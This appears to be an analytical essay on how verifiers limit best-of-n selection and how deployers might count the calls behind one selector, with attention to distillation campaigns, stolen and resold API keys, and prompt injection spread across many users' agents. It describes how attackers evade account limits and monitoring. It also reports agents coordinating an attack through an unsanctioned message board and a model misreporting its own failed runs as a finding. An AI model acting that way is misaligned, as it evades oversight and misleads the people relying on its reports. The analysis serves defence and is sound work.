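Call an output good if it is what the selector wants, which for an attacker may be something harmful. Suppose a share p of the samples for some prompt is good, and a verifier judges each sample separately. It accepts a good output with probability t and a bad one with probability f. A sample is then both good and accepted with probability pt, and both bad and accepted with probability (1−p)f. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted output is good:

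p/(1−p) × t/f.

The verifier's acceptance of a sample multiplies the odds that the sample is good by t/f, however many samples are drawn. Suppose 1% of samples are good (p = 1%), and the verifier accepts every good sample (t = 1) and 1% of bad ones (f = 1%). Among 10,000 samples, it accepts all 100 good ones and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about half of what it accepts is good. Among a million samples, it accepts 10,000 good and 9,900 bad, which is the same share. More sampling therefore raises the chance that the verifier accepts something without changing the chance that an accepted sample is good.

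| Chance of accepting a bad output (t = 1) | Share of accepted outputs that are good, p = 1% | Same, p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no test at all) | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A verifier is useful only if f, the rate at which it wrongly accepts bad outputs, is well below p, the chance that a single sample is the wanted output. Rarer goals therefore need better verifiers. The bound mnp, for m calls capped at n samples each, holds even if the verifier is perfect. After 250,000 calls with a cap of four, the bound reaches 1 for a one-in-a-million output, so it no longer limits the chance of finding one. But a selector whose verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad outputs would still pick the wanted output in only about one in 10,000 searches.

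A selector can get past the limit by improving the verifier. A second test whose mistakes are independent of the first's multiplies the odds again by its own t/f. Two such tests that each pass 1% of bad outputs together pass 0.01%. Running the same test twice usually adds nothing, because a bug the test does not cover will get through both times.

### Having the right answer and finding it

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues treat generating a correct sample and identifying it as separate problems. They define *coverage* as the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and *precision* as a selector's ability to identify the correct samples. On MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.44% with 10,000.

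The paper then tested three ways of choosing an answer without knowing which was right: taking the most common answer, taking the one a reward model scored highest, or taking a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same hundredfold increase in samples, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, although the samples nearly always included a right answer.

Voting fails here because a wrong answer can be more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more certain to win. The reward model could have done better in principle. When Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to easier problems, over 90% used valid reasoning, so most of the right answers were not lucky guesses and a better verifier would have had valid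 reasoning to detect.

Results for software were much more encouraging. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in open-source programs, one model fixed 15.9% with a single sample and 56% with 250, as judged by each program's own tests. But those tests were both the verifier and the final grade, so a wrong fix that passed them counted as a success.

For 11.3% of the SWE-bench problems, test results for the same code also varied between runs. In a set of programming contest problems, the tests rejected at least one known correct solution for 35 of the 122 problems checked. Rejecting correct code lowers t, which requires more samples and, unless f also falls, makes accepted code less likely to be correct.

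### Programs that retry until the tests pass

To measure how many wrong programs a selector accepts, a researcher needs a stricter test that the selector never uses. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two sets of short programming tasks that come with ordinary tests and a much larger set of hidden tests. They let models retry until a program passed the ordinary tests, then ran the hidden ones. Typical failures on the hidden tests included a function that turned decimals into whole numbers and one that could not handle an empty input.

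Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have raised them to that accuracy. Most of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of false successes rises with the number of attempts. The odds above are constant for one task, but a program working through many tasks finishes the easy ones first. They describe this with a model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. The model treats 58% of tasks as easy, with samples right 87% of the time, and 42% as hard, with samples right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones, so t/f is 4. About 96% of accepted programs are then correct on easy tasks, but only 37% are on hard ones. The table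 is calculated from these figures.

| Attempt that first passes the tests | Share of all tasks | Share of these programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 84% |
| Second | 15% | 58% |
| Third | 7% | 42% |
| Fourth | 4% | 38% |
| Later | 8% | 37% |

With unlimited attempts, some program passes the tests for every task, and about 72% of these programs are correct. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the code should stop after two attempts, because from the third attempt onwards it accepts more wrong programs than right ones. If the harm is twice the good, the code should try only once. In the experiments themselves, when the harm was set at four times the good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models examined, even with computing treated as free. For some models, the best number was much higher when the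 harm was set low.

Humans wrote these tests for short functions, but orchestration code often has to rely on model-written tests. Stroebl and colleagues leave open how that changes the result, though they expect such tests to also reject some correct programs.

Tests that check only whether a function works are as likely to pass flawed code as sound code, so retrying leaves the programmer's chance of unknowingly keeping flawed code at p.

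### Choosing by score

Many selectors score each output and keep the one with the highest score. This resembles using a verifier whose standard rises with the number of samples. As the standard rises, both t and f fall, and the kept output improves only while f falls faster than t. If some of the very highest scores are mistakes, raising the standard eventually makes the kept output worse.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that applies to every way of choosing by score, including best-of-n. It depends on two quantities. One is ε², the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary samples. The other is C, the average density ratio of the outputs that an ideal selector would return. If someone knows only these two figures about a scorer, no selection method can guarantee an average true quality closer to the ideal than

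¼ √(C ε²).

In the example with 1% good outputs, an ideal selector makes each good output 100 times as likely, so C is 100. A scorer that gives a score of 1 to every good output and to 1% of bad ones has a mean squared error of about 0.01. The formula then gives 0.25, so in the worst case even the best method falls at least 25 percentage points short of always returning a good output. Accepting any output the scorer rates as good falls short by about 50 percentage points.

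Best-of-n eventually gets worse with more samples. Huang and colleagues propose a method that avoids this by no longer favouring higher scores past a certain point, and they prove that drawing more samples does not make its outputs worse.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. It measures a scorer's error by how often the scorer puts two typical answers in the wrong order, which is closer to how developers train reward models, and it measures success by win rate. By those measures, best-of-n is as good as any method if n is well chosen, but with too large an n it still exploits the scorer's mistakes. Outside selectors may find it hard to choose n well, because the best n depends on how the score goes wrong, and finding that out requires outputs that someone has already graded reliably.

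### Proof checkers, tests and model judges

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a perfect verifier. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so f is practically zero and every extra sample can help. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Software tests come next, and their f depends on how much of the program's behaviour they cover. For essays, designs, research plans and most other work, orchestration code has no such test and usually relies on another model to judge the output.

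Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a model judge for the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The judge opened the finished files and decided whether a client would accept them. Its developers set its standard so that it accepted about as many projects as human evaluators did across four earlier models, then used it on two newer ones.

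| Model that did the work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge | Largest possible share of the judge's acceptances that were good | Largest possible t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% | 9 |

The last two columns assume that the judge accepted every project that people accepted. If it missed some, both figures are lower. A t/f of 8 is useful when 6% of outputs are good, but when only 1 in 1,000 is good, more than 99% of accepted outputs would still be bad.

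The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so an automated grader can track progress even when it can't determine whether a given piece of work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety attributes the failures to the difficulty of judging, which requires operating the same professional software as the original work. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge had to inspect the 3D file to notice that the actual model was crude.

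Models also favor their own outputs. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) reports a hiring experiment in which models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even after controlling for content quality. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater ability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. The bias is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer.

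When orchestration code uses one model both to write 100 versions and to judge them, a bias toward its own style may not favour any one version over the others. But the bias could make the judge accept all of them too readily, which raises f, or pass over a better alternative from another source.

A model can also misread its own results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), by Hong, Burnham and Bye of the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A program that only looked for a striking result would have kept this one, because the mistake was in the experiment's design. Hong and colleagues conclude that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Epoch does now partly automate one simple task,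 making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Users who ask again until they agree

Users who regenerate an answer can often judge the new one only by whether it seems right. That is the right test for a wedding speech, which is supposed to please the user, but on a question of fact it selects answers that agree with what the user already believes.

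Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, independently on each draw, and the user's belief is correct for 60% of the questions. The user re-rolls until an answer matches that belief, or keeps the last answer after a fixed number of tries. The final answer therefore matches the user's belief, whether right or wrong, unless every answer contradicts it.

| Most answers the user will read | Chance that the kept answer is correct |
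|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 64% |
| No limit | 60% |

One re-roll helps a little, because the user knows something and a second answer can correct an unlucky first one. With further re-rolls, accuracy falls towards the 60% the user would get alone, and eventually the model adds confidence but no accuracy. This happens for the same reason as in programs that retry until the tests pass. Most questions on which the user is right end at the first or second answer, so those that continue are increasingly ones on which the user is wrong.

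A cap on samples per call cannot stop a user from asking again until an answer supports their belief, since they can do this with one sample per call. In this case, a deployer could help more by showing several answers at once. A user who sees four answers against their belief and one for it has a reason to doubt the belief, but can easily overlook that pattern when discarding answers one at a time.

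### Researchers who choose the result they want

Selection for agreement has been easiest to measure in research, where a statistical test gives a definite answer. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, then test whether two groups of texts differ. For example, a model might label each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. The choice of model and the wording of the instructions affect the labels, and therefore the conclusion.

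Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much freedom this gives a researcher. They use "hacking" in the statistical sense, for choices of model and prompt that lead to a false conclusion. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets, with human labels to serve as the truth, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts.
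2. They had 18 models label the texts, with at least five reasonable prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels.
3. They tested every hypothesis once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and compared the conclusions.

For hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, a randomly chosen prompt produced a false one in 26% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. A researcher free to choose among all the models and prompts could find a false difference for 94.4% of these hypotheses. When there was a real difference, the researcher could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%.

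Treating a significant result as the verifier's acceptance connects these figures to the limit. With GPT-4o and a random prompt, the test was significant in 68% of cases with a real difference and 26% of cases without one, so t/f is about 2.6 and a significant result is some evidence of a difference. When the model and prompt could be chosen freely, a significant result could be found in 96.2% of cases with a real difference and 94.4% of cases without one, so t/f is 1.02 and a significant result is almost no evidence that the difference exists.

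When the choice was restricted to the seven best models, the share of false differences that at least one combination of model and prompt could produce fell to 69.7%. Those models gave false results about 27% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the 35 combinations would have produced at least one false result for virtually every hypothesis. The remaining 30% had none because the models tend to make the same mistakes, so some hypotheses are easy to get wrong and others are very hard. Success rates on lists of harmful requests level off for a similar reason.

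Every model in this experiment ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to make it give the same answer each time. The variation came from changing the prompt wording and the model, not from repeated sampling. A sample cap at any one company would therefore have made no difference, and a researcher doing this in practice would spread the calls over several companies' models.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of models and prompts in advance and report the results of every combination they try. A small number of human labels also helps. Using only 100 human labels, and no model labels, kept false positives to around 10%, whereas adding model labels without a statistical correction raised them to 30–40%. With so few labels, however, researchers miss many real differences.

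### Attackers who can and cannot check the result

An attacker who uses prompt injection to make an AI agent send back a file knows the attack has worked when the file arrives. Someone looking for an input that crashes a program can test each candidate on their own copy. For goals like these, f is close to zero and each check takes almost no effort, so the attacker gets nearly the full benefit of every attempt.

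Other goals are much harder to check. If a model gives 100 versions of a dangerous scientific procedure and only one works, an attacker without expert knowledge may not be able to tell which. Without any test, t/f is 1 and the attacker's chance of picking the working version stays at 1%. In such cases, success rates on harmful requests can overstate the danger, because a judge decides which answers count and the attacker may not have an equally good judge.

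An attacker can sometimes buy a better test, and the cost of testing then becomes the limit. Suppose a reliable check costs $1,000 and a call costs one cent. If 1% of outputs are good, the attacker needs 100 checks on average, so the calls cost $1 and the checks cost $100,000. If a knowledgeable friend or another model can first discard 90% of the bad outputs without losing any good ones, about 9% of the remaining outputs are good, and the attacker needs about 11 checks, which cost $11,000. Making calls scarcer for this attacker therefore gains the deployer little compared with refusing to help with the checking.

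Failed checks can also put the attacker at risk. Trying stolen passwords or faulty attack code on a real target may alert its owner, so an easy test on a private copy is far more useful than one on the target itself.

### How to measure real selectors

The most useful experiment would give real users and orchestration code outputs of known quality and record which ones they keep. For users, a company could log, with volunteers' permission, how many answers they read and which one they used. Experts could then grade the kept and discarded answers without knowing which had been kept.

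The win rate from the first section summarizes the result in one number. A perfect chooser among n samples beats a fresh sample at most n/(n+1) of the time. If users each read 25 speeches but their choices beat a fresh one only 80% of the time, they choose no better than a perfect chooser among four would. For matters of taste, the users themselves would have to grade the outputs later, without knowing which version they had picked.

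Win rates measure ordinary quality but are of little use for assessing rare outputs, for which a tester needs t and f. For a tester to be 95% confident that a verifier accepts fewer than one bad output in 10,000, the verifier would have to reject about 30,000 bad outputs without a mistake. These outputs should come from the model that the selector will use, since the Remote Labor Index judge looked well calibrated until newer models produced more convincing failures. They should also include outputs that survive many rounds of selection, because the verifier's mistakes are concentrated among them.

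For orchestration code, the tester could repeat Stroebl and colleagues' experiment with current models and model-written tests, and plot true accuracy against the number of samples. If accuracy keeps pace with coverage, the code can nearly always pick out a correct output when the samples include one. If accuracy flattens after five or ten samples, as it did in several of the experiments above, further calls add cost and risk but do very little to select for what the user wants.

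## Whether a deployer can count the calls that serve one selector

A deployer could bound the total selection by stopping each selector after a fixed number of calls, however good the selector's verifier was. To do that, it would have to know which calls came from the same selector. It sees only which account made each call, and a person can hold many accounts or share one with many others.

Suppose a deployer compares four samples per call and allows 100 calls over each account's lifetime. If a harmful output has a one in a million chance per sample, the bound mnp limits one account's chance of obtaining it to 1 in 2,500. A selector with 20,000 accounts can make two million calls, which raises the bound to 8, and a bound above 1 doesn't limit a probability. To hold that selector to a one in ten chance, the deployer could allow its accounts only 25,000 calls in total, an average of 1.25 each.

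### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies used proxy services that resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

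Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. If the campaigns lasted three months, each account averaged roughly seven a day, which is ordinary use. The table shows how far a deployer would have to lower a lifetime quota to make a difference, counting each exchange as one call.

| Lifetime quota per account | Calls available to 24,000 accounts | When someone who asks ten questions a day runs out | When a programmer making 5,000 calls a month runs out |
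|---|---|---|---|
| 670 | 16 million | after 67 days | after 4 days |
| 67 | 1.6 million | after a week | on the first day |
| 7 | 170,000 | on the first day | in about an hour |

Seven calls per account would have been enough for DeepSeek's whole campaign, which Anthropic puts at over 150,000 exchanges. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. A quota of 670 calls per account would have forced it to use about 5,000 accounts, a quarter of the number that one proxy network was already running.

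Bans are little more effective against so many accounts. In the earlier example of a race between success and detection, an attacker needed about 51 accounts per success, so a network of 20,000 is enough for nearly 400 successes.

Anthropic found these campaigns by looking across accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning. That request looks harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic then used IP addresses and request metadata to identify who was responsible, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account.

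Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three at over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This is good evidence that a deployer can sometimes link thousands of accounts, but weaker evidence that it can count the calls behind one person's choice. These companies were practising *distillation*, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which required huge numbers of answers on the same few subjects. An attacker who wants a single output and needs 1,000 attempts to get it could spread them over the 20,000-account network so that 19 accounts in 20 never made one. Anthropic also gives no estimate of how many campaigns it missed.

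Counting outputs would also miss some of what the calls contributed. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, using it as a reward model for DeepSeek's own training. Such calls, without adding candidates of their own, give the caller a better verifier for candidates from elsewhere.

In response, Anthropic has built classifiers for distillation traffic and tools for spotting coordinated accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which the campaigns had most often exploited. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training a copy without making them worse for customers. Google is targeted too, and its *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) describes frequent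 attempts by private-sector organisations around the world to extract its models' abilities.

### Stolen and resold access

Unlike someone misusing their own fraudulent accounts, a thief who takes a real customer's *API key* makes calls through another person's account. The key is the secret string a provider uses to identify which account to bill, so the calls are made under the name of a customer who may have passed every identity check.

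Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is about this kind of theft. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports its main figures, which are fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Some thieves now specialise in breaking in, while others run "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and resell it to criminals.

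Theft also removes much of the expense that a per-call cap was meant to impose on the caller. The 250,000 calls in the earlier example cost $2,500, but with a stolen key the victim pays. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports from Google's investigation that one resale service offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, and that one attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. At that speed, 250,000 calls take less than four hours, compared with 17 days at ten calls a minute.

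A firm limit on the victim's spending would help, but it has to be high enough to cover the victim's own work. If a company normally spends $1,000 a day on AI and sets its limit at $2,000, a thief can still make 100,000 one-cent calls a day. Limits should be more effective for customers who don't use AI. David reports that in several incidents the thieves switched on an AI service the victim had never used. A default limit of zero would at least have made them find a way to raise the limit first.

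Counting calls by account is inaccurate when customers use a mixer. The mixer spreads one customer's calls across many keys, so each key's count omits the calls that customer made through the others. It also sends many customers' calls through one key, along with the key owner's legitimate calls, so each customer's calls are only part of that key's total.

The tools for this are easy to get. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group with links to China that tried to use a public script to open premium accounts and immediately cancel them. The script reportedly gets past CAPTCHA puzzles and text-message codes. A second group used a gateway program that pools Claude, Gemini and OpenAI accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that such gateways can hide individual usage patterns from safety monitoring, and suggests that providers look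 for signs of them in network data. Those signs could show that a call came through a reseller, but not which of its customers made it.

Attackers have used resold access. Anthropic (2026) describes a "hacktivist" who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. In November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributes attackers' falling costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

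The NCSC adds that these attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, though stealthier software may change that. The organisation under attack sees every failed attempt on its systems, whichever model or account produced it, so it may be able to count attempts that no deployer could link. This works for break-ins, but not for goals an attacker can pursue in private, such as finding a flaw in a downloaded copy of a program.

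### Attempts that arrive through other people's calls

Counting calls by account does not show how many attempts a prompt injection attacker has made, even if each account belongs to one honest, verified person. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a web page and 5,000 people's agents each read the page once. If each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying, which was the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5 in the tests described earlier, about ten will obey. Each account is involved in only one attempt, and a quota or ban based on these attempts would penalize the victims.

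A deployer could instead count calls by content, looking for the same hidden text in what many agents read. It would have to keep and compare material from its customers' emails and files as well as public web pages. An attacker could also try to avoid a match by showing each visitor a differently worded version. If the hidden instruction tells the agent to send back a file, the attacker learns which wordings work from the files that arrive, and can improve the attack without opening an account.

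Several callers can also become one selector by sharing what they find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated an attack through an unsanctioned message board. People who post working prompts on a forum similarly pool their attempts. If 1,000 people make ten attempts each and publish whatever succeeds, every reader benefits from 10,000 attempts, although nobody has exceeded a modest quota or used a false name.

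### Models that anyone can download

No deployer can count the calls when someone runs a model on their own computers. A company that hosts a downloadable model can count its own customers' calls, but customers who dislike its limit can move to another host or run the model themselves. A limit on a closed model therefore matters most for outputs that downloadable models can't yet produce.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between downloadable and closed models with a general-ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

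The gap changes with each release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and it grew daily after that. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both figures are for models the public can use, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

A general index doesn't show how likely an older or weaker model is to produce one particular output, which is what matters to someone who can try without limit. Suppose a closed model produces what an attacker wants once in 1,000 samples on average, and the deployer limits the attacker to 100 samples. The attacker then has a 9.5% chance of success. The table shows what the attacker would need to get the same chance from a downloaded model if each sample costs a cent to run.

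| Chance per sample with the downloaded model | Samples needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 2,000 | $20 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 million | $100,000 |

The attacker also needs a verifier that can pick out one success among so many failures. For someone hunting software flaws with a reliable automatic test, a downloaded model that succeeds 20 times less often per sample is an inexpensive substitute. The limit on the closed model protects against this attacker only where the downloaded model almost never succeeds.

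Where the limit does work, it mostly delays the danger. A three-month delay can be valuable if the danger is a software flaw that the developers can fix before downloadable models can find it. The delay helps much less with a dangerous laboratory procedure, which works just as well three months later.

Some kinds of selection depend on the deployer's own model, however good the alternatives are. Most people who regenerate answers in a popular assistant won't install another model to get past a limit, so the limit still affects what they select by accident. A company that wants to copy the newest Claude model needs that model's outputs. An attacker who wants a particular company's agent to leak a file has to expose that agent to the attack, though they can test it on a downloaded model first.

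### Linking calls by how they look

The least intrusive remedy for honest users is to leave sign-up alone and infer from behaviour which accounts work together. This inference becomes more accurate as each account makes more calls. Suppose two randomly chosen accounts have one chance in a million of sharing an operator, and each call that fits a common pattern multiplies the odds by 1.1. It takes about 145 such calls to reach even odds, and after 670 the evidence is overwhelming. An account that contributes only 20 attempts to a search raises the odds less than sevenfold, to below one in 100,000. The accounts in a campaign on the scale of MiniMax's are therefore much easier to link than those in a search of 1,000 attempts spread over 50 accounts.

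A deployer could act on weaker evidence, but false links add up quickly because there are so many pairs of accounts. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If the system wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it makes 500,000 false links, so the average account has one. The errors compound if the deployer treats chains of linked accounts as one group, because in a random network a large share of members join into a single cluster once they average more than one link each. At an average of two false links per account, about 80% of honest accounts would seem to belong to the same operator.

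Requiring two kinds of evidence greatly reduces the number of false links between accounts. If similar prompts and matching payment details each wrongly link one unrelated pair in 10,000, and their errors are independent, only one unrelated pair in 100 million matches on both, or about 5,000 pairs among a million accounts. But unrelated accounts often share several similarities at once. Three hundred students who paste the same assignment into an assistant on the same evening, from the same campus network, look a lot like a coordinated campaign.

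The harm from a false link also depends on how the deployer responds. The students may have to wait if linked accounts share a quota for closely related requests, but they all lose their accounts if the deployer bans them. A shared quota is enough to limit m, so a deployer can bound selection without proving that anyone has done wrong.

To link calls, the deployer has to retain prompts, or something derived from them, along with timing, payment and network data. Retaining this data is the main privacy drawback of linking calls. If the deployer deletes the records after 30 days, a selector can wait a month and the count restarts. Keeping them for years gives the deployer a detailed record of what every customer has asked, including the great majority who never searched for anything harmful.

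### Sharing between companies

Programs that pool Claude, Gemini and OpenAI accounts let one person spread a search over several companies, so no company sees all of it. Sharing records would let the companies add up the calls, but that alone would help only a little. If five companies each allow a person 100 calls, someone who uses all five gets 500, which is five times the limit. Someone with 20,000 accounts that a company fails to link gets 20,000 times the limit.

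Sharing information between companies is more useful for recognising such networks. Anthropic says industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which in some cases helped it confirm who was behind a campaign. If one company has tied a payment card or group of internet addresses to a proxy service, that can give another company the second piece of evidence it needs.

Companies can exchange indicators like these without exchanging what people wrote, which protects privacy better than a common database of prompts. But if every provider acts on the same list, a person wrongly flagged by one of them may lose access to all the leading models at once, rather than being able to switch to another provider. Any shared list would therefore need an appeals process and an expiry date for each entry.

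### Identity checks and proof of personhood

Identity checks are meant to limit how many accounts one person can open. Text-message codes do this poorly because software can complete the check automatically. Anthropic asks some users for a government ID and a live selfie, which are harder to fake. But this requirement excludes people without suitable documents and discourages people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an illness or an abusive partner. It also leaves the company or a contractor holding identity documents that would attract thieves.

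*Proof of personhood* schemes aim to make identities just as scarce while revealing less about the people who hold them. An issuer uses documents or a body scan to check that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them one. Cryptography can turn this credential into a different pseudonym for each service. The service can tell that the same person has returned, but not who they are, and two services can't match their records. A deployer could then set one quota per pseudonym, however many accounts the person opens.

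That protection also limits the deployer, because separate pseudonyms prevent companies from adding up one person's calls across services. A common pseudonym would let them do this, but it would also let them assemble everything that person had asked any of them.

Neither method stops people from lending or selling their credentials. If credentials rented for $10 a month each, a company that wanted 24,000 of them would pay $240,000 a month, which would add 1.5 cents per call if it made 16 million calls in that month. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts under a lifetime quota of 100 would pay $100 for ten credentials. This might deter a casual user, but not someone who expects to make thousands of dollars from the result. But recruiting thousands of willing people is much harder to hide than opening thousands of accounts, so personhood checks may hinder large networks more than small searches.

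Calls from business customers are even harder to attribute to one selector. Their programs run continuously on behalf of many people, and nobody is present to prove personhood for each call. An organisation's quota has to cover all its legitimate work, so a thief or a dishonest employee can make many calls within it. The safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends for end users work only if the business attaches them honestly, and a reseller of stolen access has a strong incentive to falsify them.

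A deployer can reduce these drawbacks by requiring strong identification only for risky work, such as searching for software flaws. Most users would then remain anonymous. But the deployer could count only the searches it recognises as risky, so this wouldn't bound selection for a harmful output that nobody had thought to look for.

### Testing whether a deployer can count

A deployer could measure how well it counts the calls that serve one selector by hiring testers to search its service for a harmless but rare output. Each search would have the same limit of 1,000 attempts. Some testers would use a single account and others ten, 100 or 1,000, opened through the usual sign-up process or rented from a proxy service that had agreed to take part. The testers should reword their requests and adapt to anything the deployer does. The staff who run the detection system shouldn't know which traffic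 comes from the test.

The most useful result would be the number of attempts a search completes before the deployer links the accounts behind it and stops it. If searches with a budget of 1,000 attempts complete 100 on average, the deployer can use 100 for m in the bound, however many accounts were involved. If they nearly always complete all 1,000, the deployer's limit isn't restricting them. The share of fraudulent accounts the deployer eventually catches is a poor measure of this, since an attacker may have succeeded long before being caught.

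The same test has to measure how often the system falsely links honest customers. It should include classes of students, offices that share a payment card and programmers who repeat one request for good reasons, because a linking system is most likely to mistake these people for a coordinated group. If the test did not measure false links, a deployer could get an excellent result by linking almost everyone.

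Planted searches show how the system handles tactics the testers thought of. A deployer can estimate how many real networks it misses by adapting a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose payment and timing data identify 12,000 fraudulent accounts, prompt patterns identify 10,000, and 6,000 appear on both lists. The first method found 60% of the accounts that the second one found. If it finds the same share of all fraudulent accounts, there are about 20,000 in total. The two lists together contain 16,000, so both methods missed about 4,000.

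This estimate assumes that being caught by one method makes an account no more likely to be caught by the other. But careless operators will tend to be caught by both methods and careful ones by neither, so the true number missed is probably higher. A third method based on different evidence, such as buying access from known resellers and seeing which accounts carry the calls, would help show how much higher.
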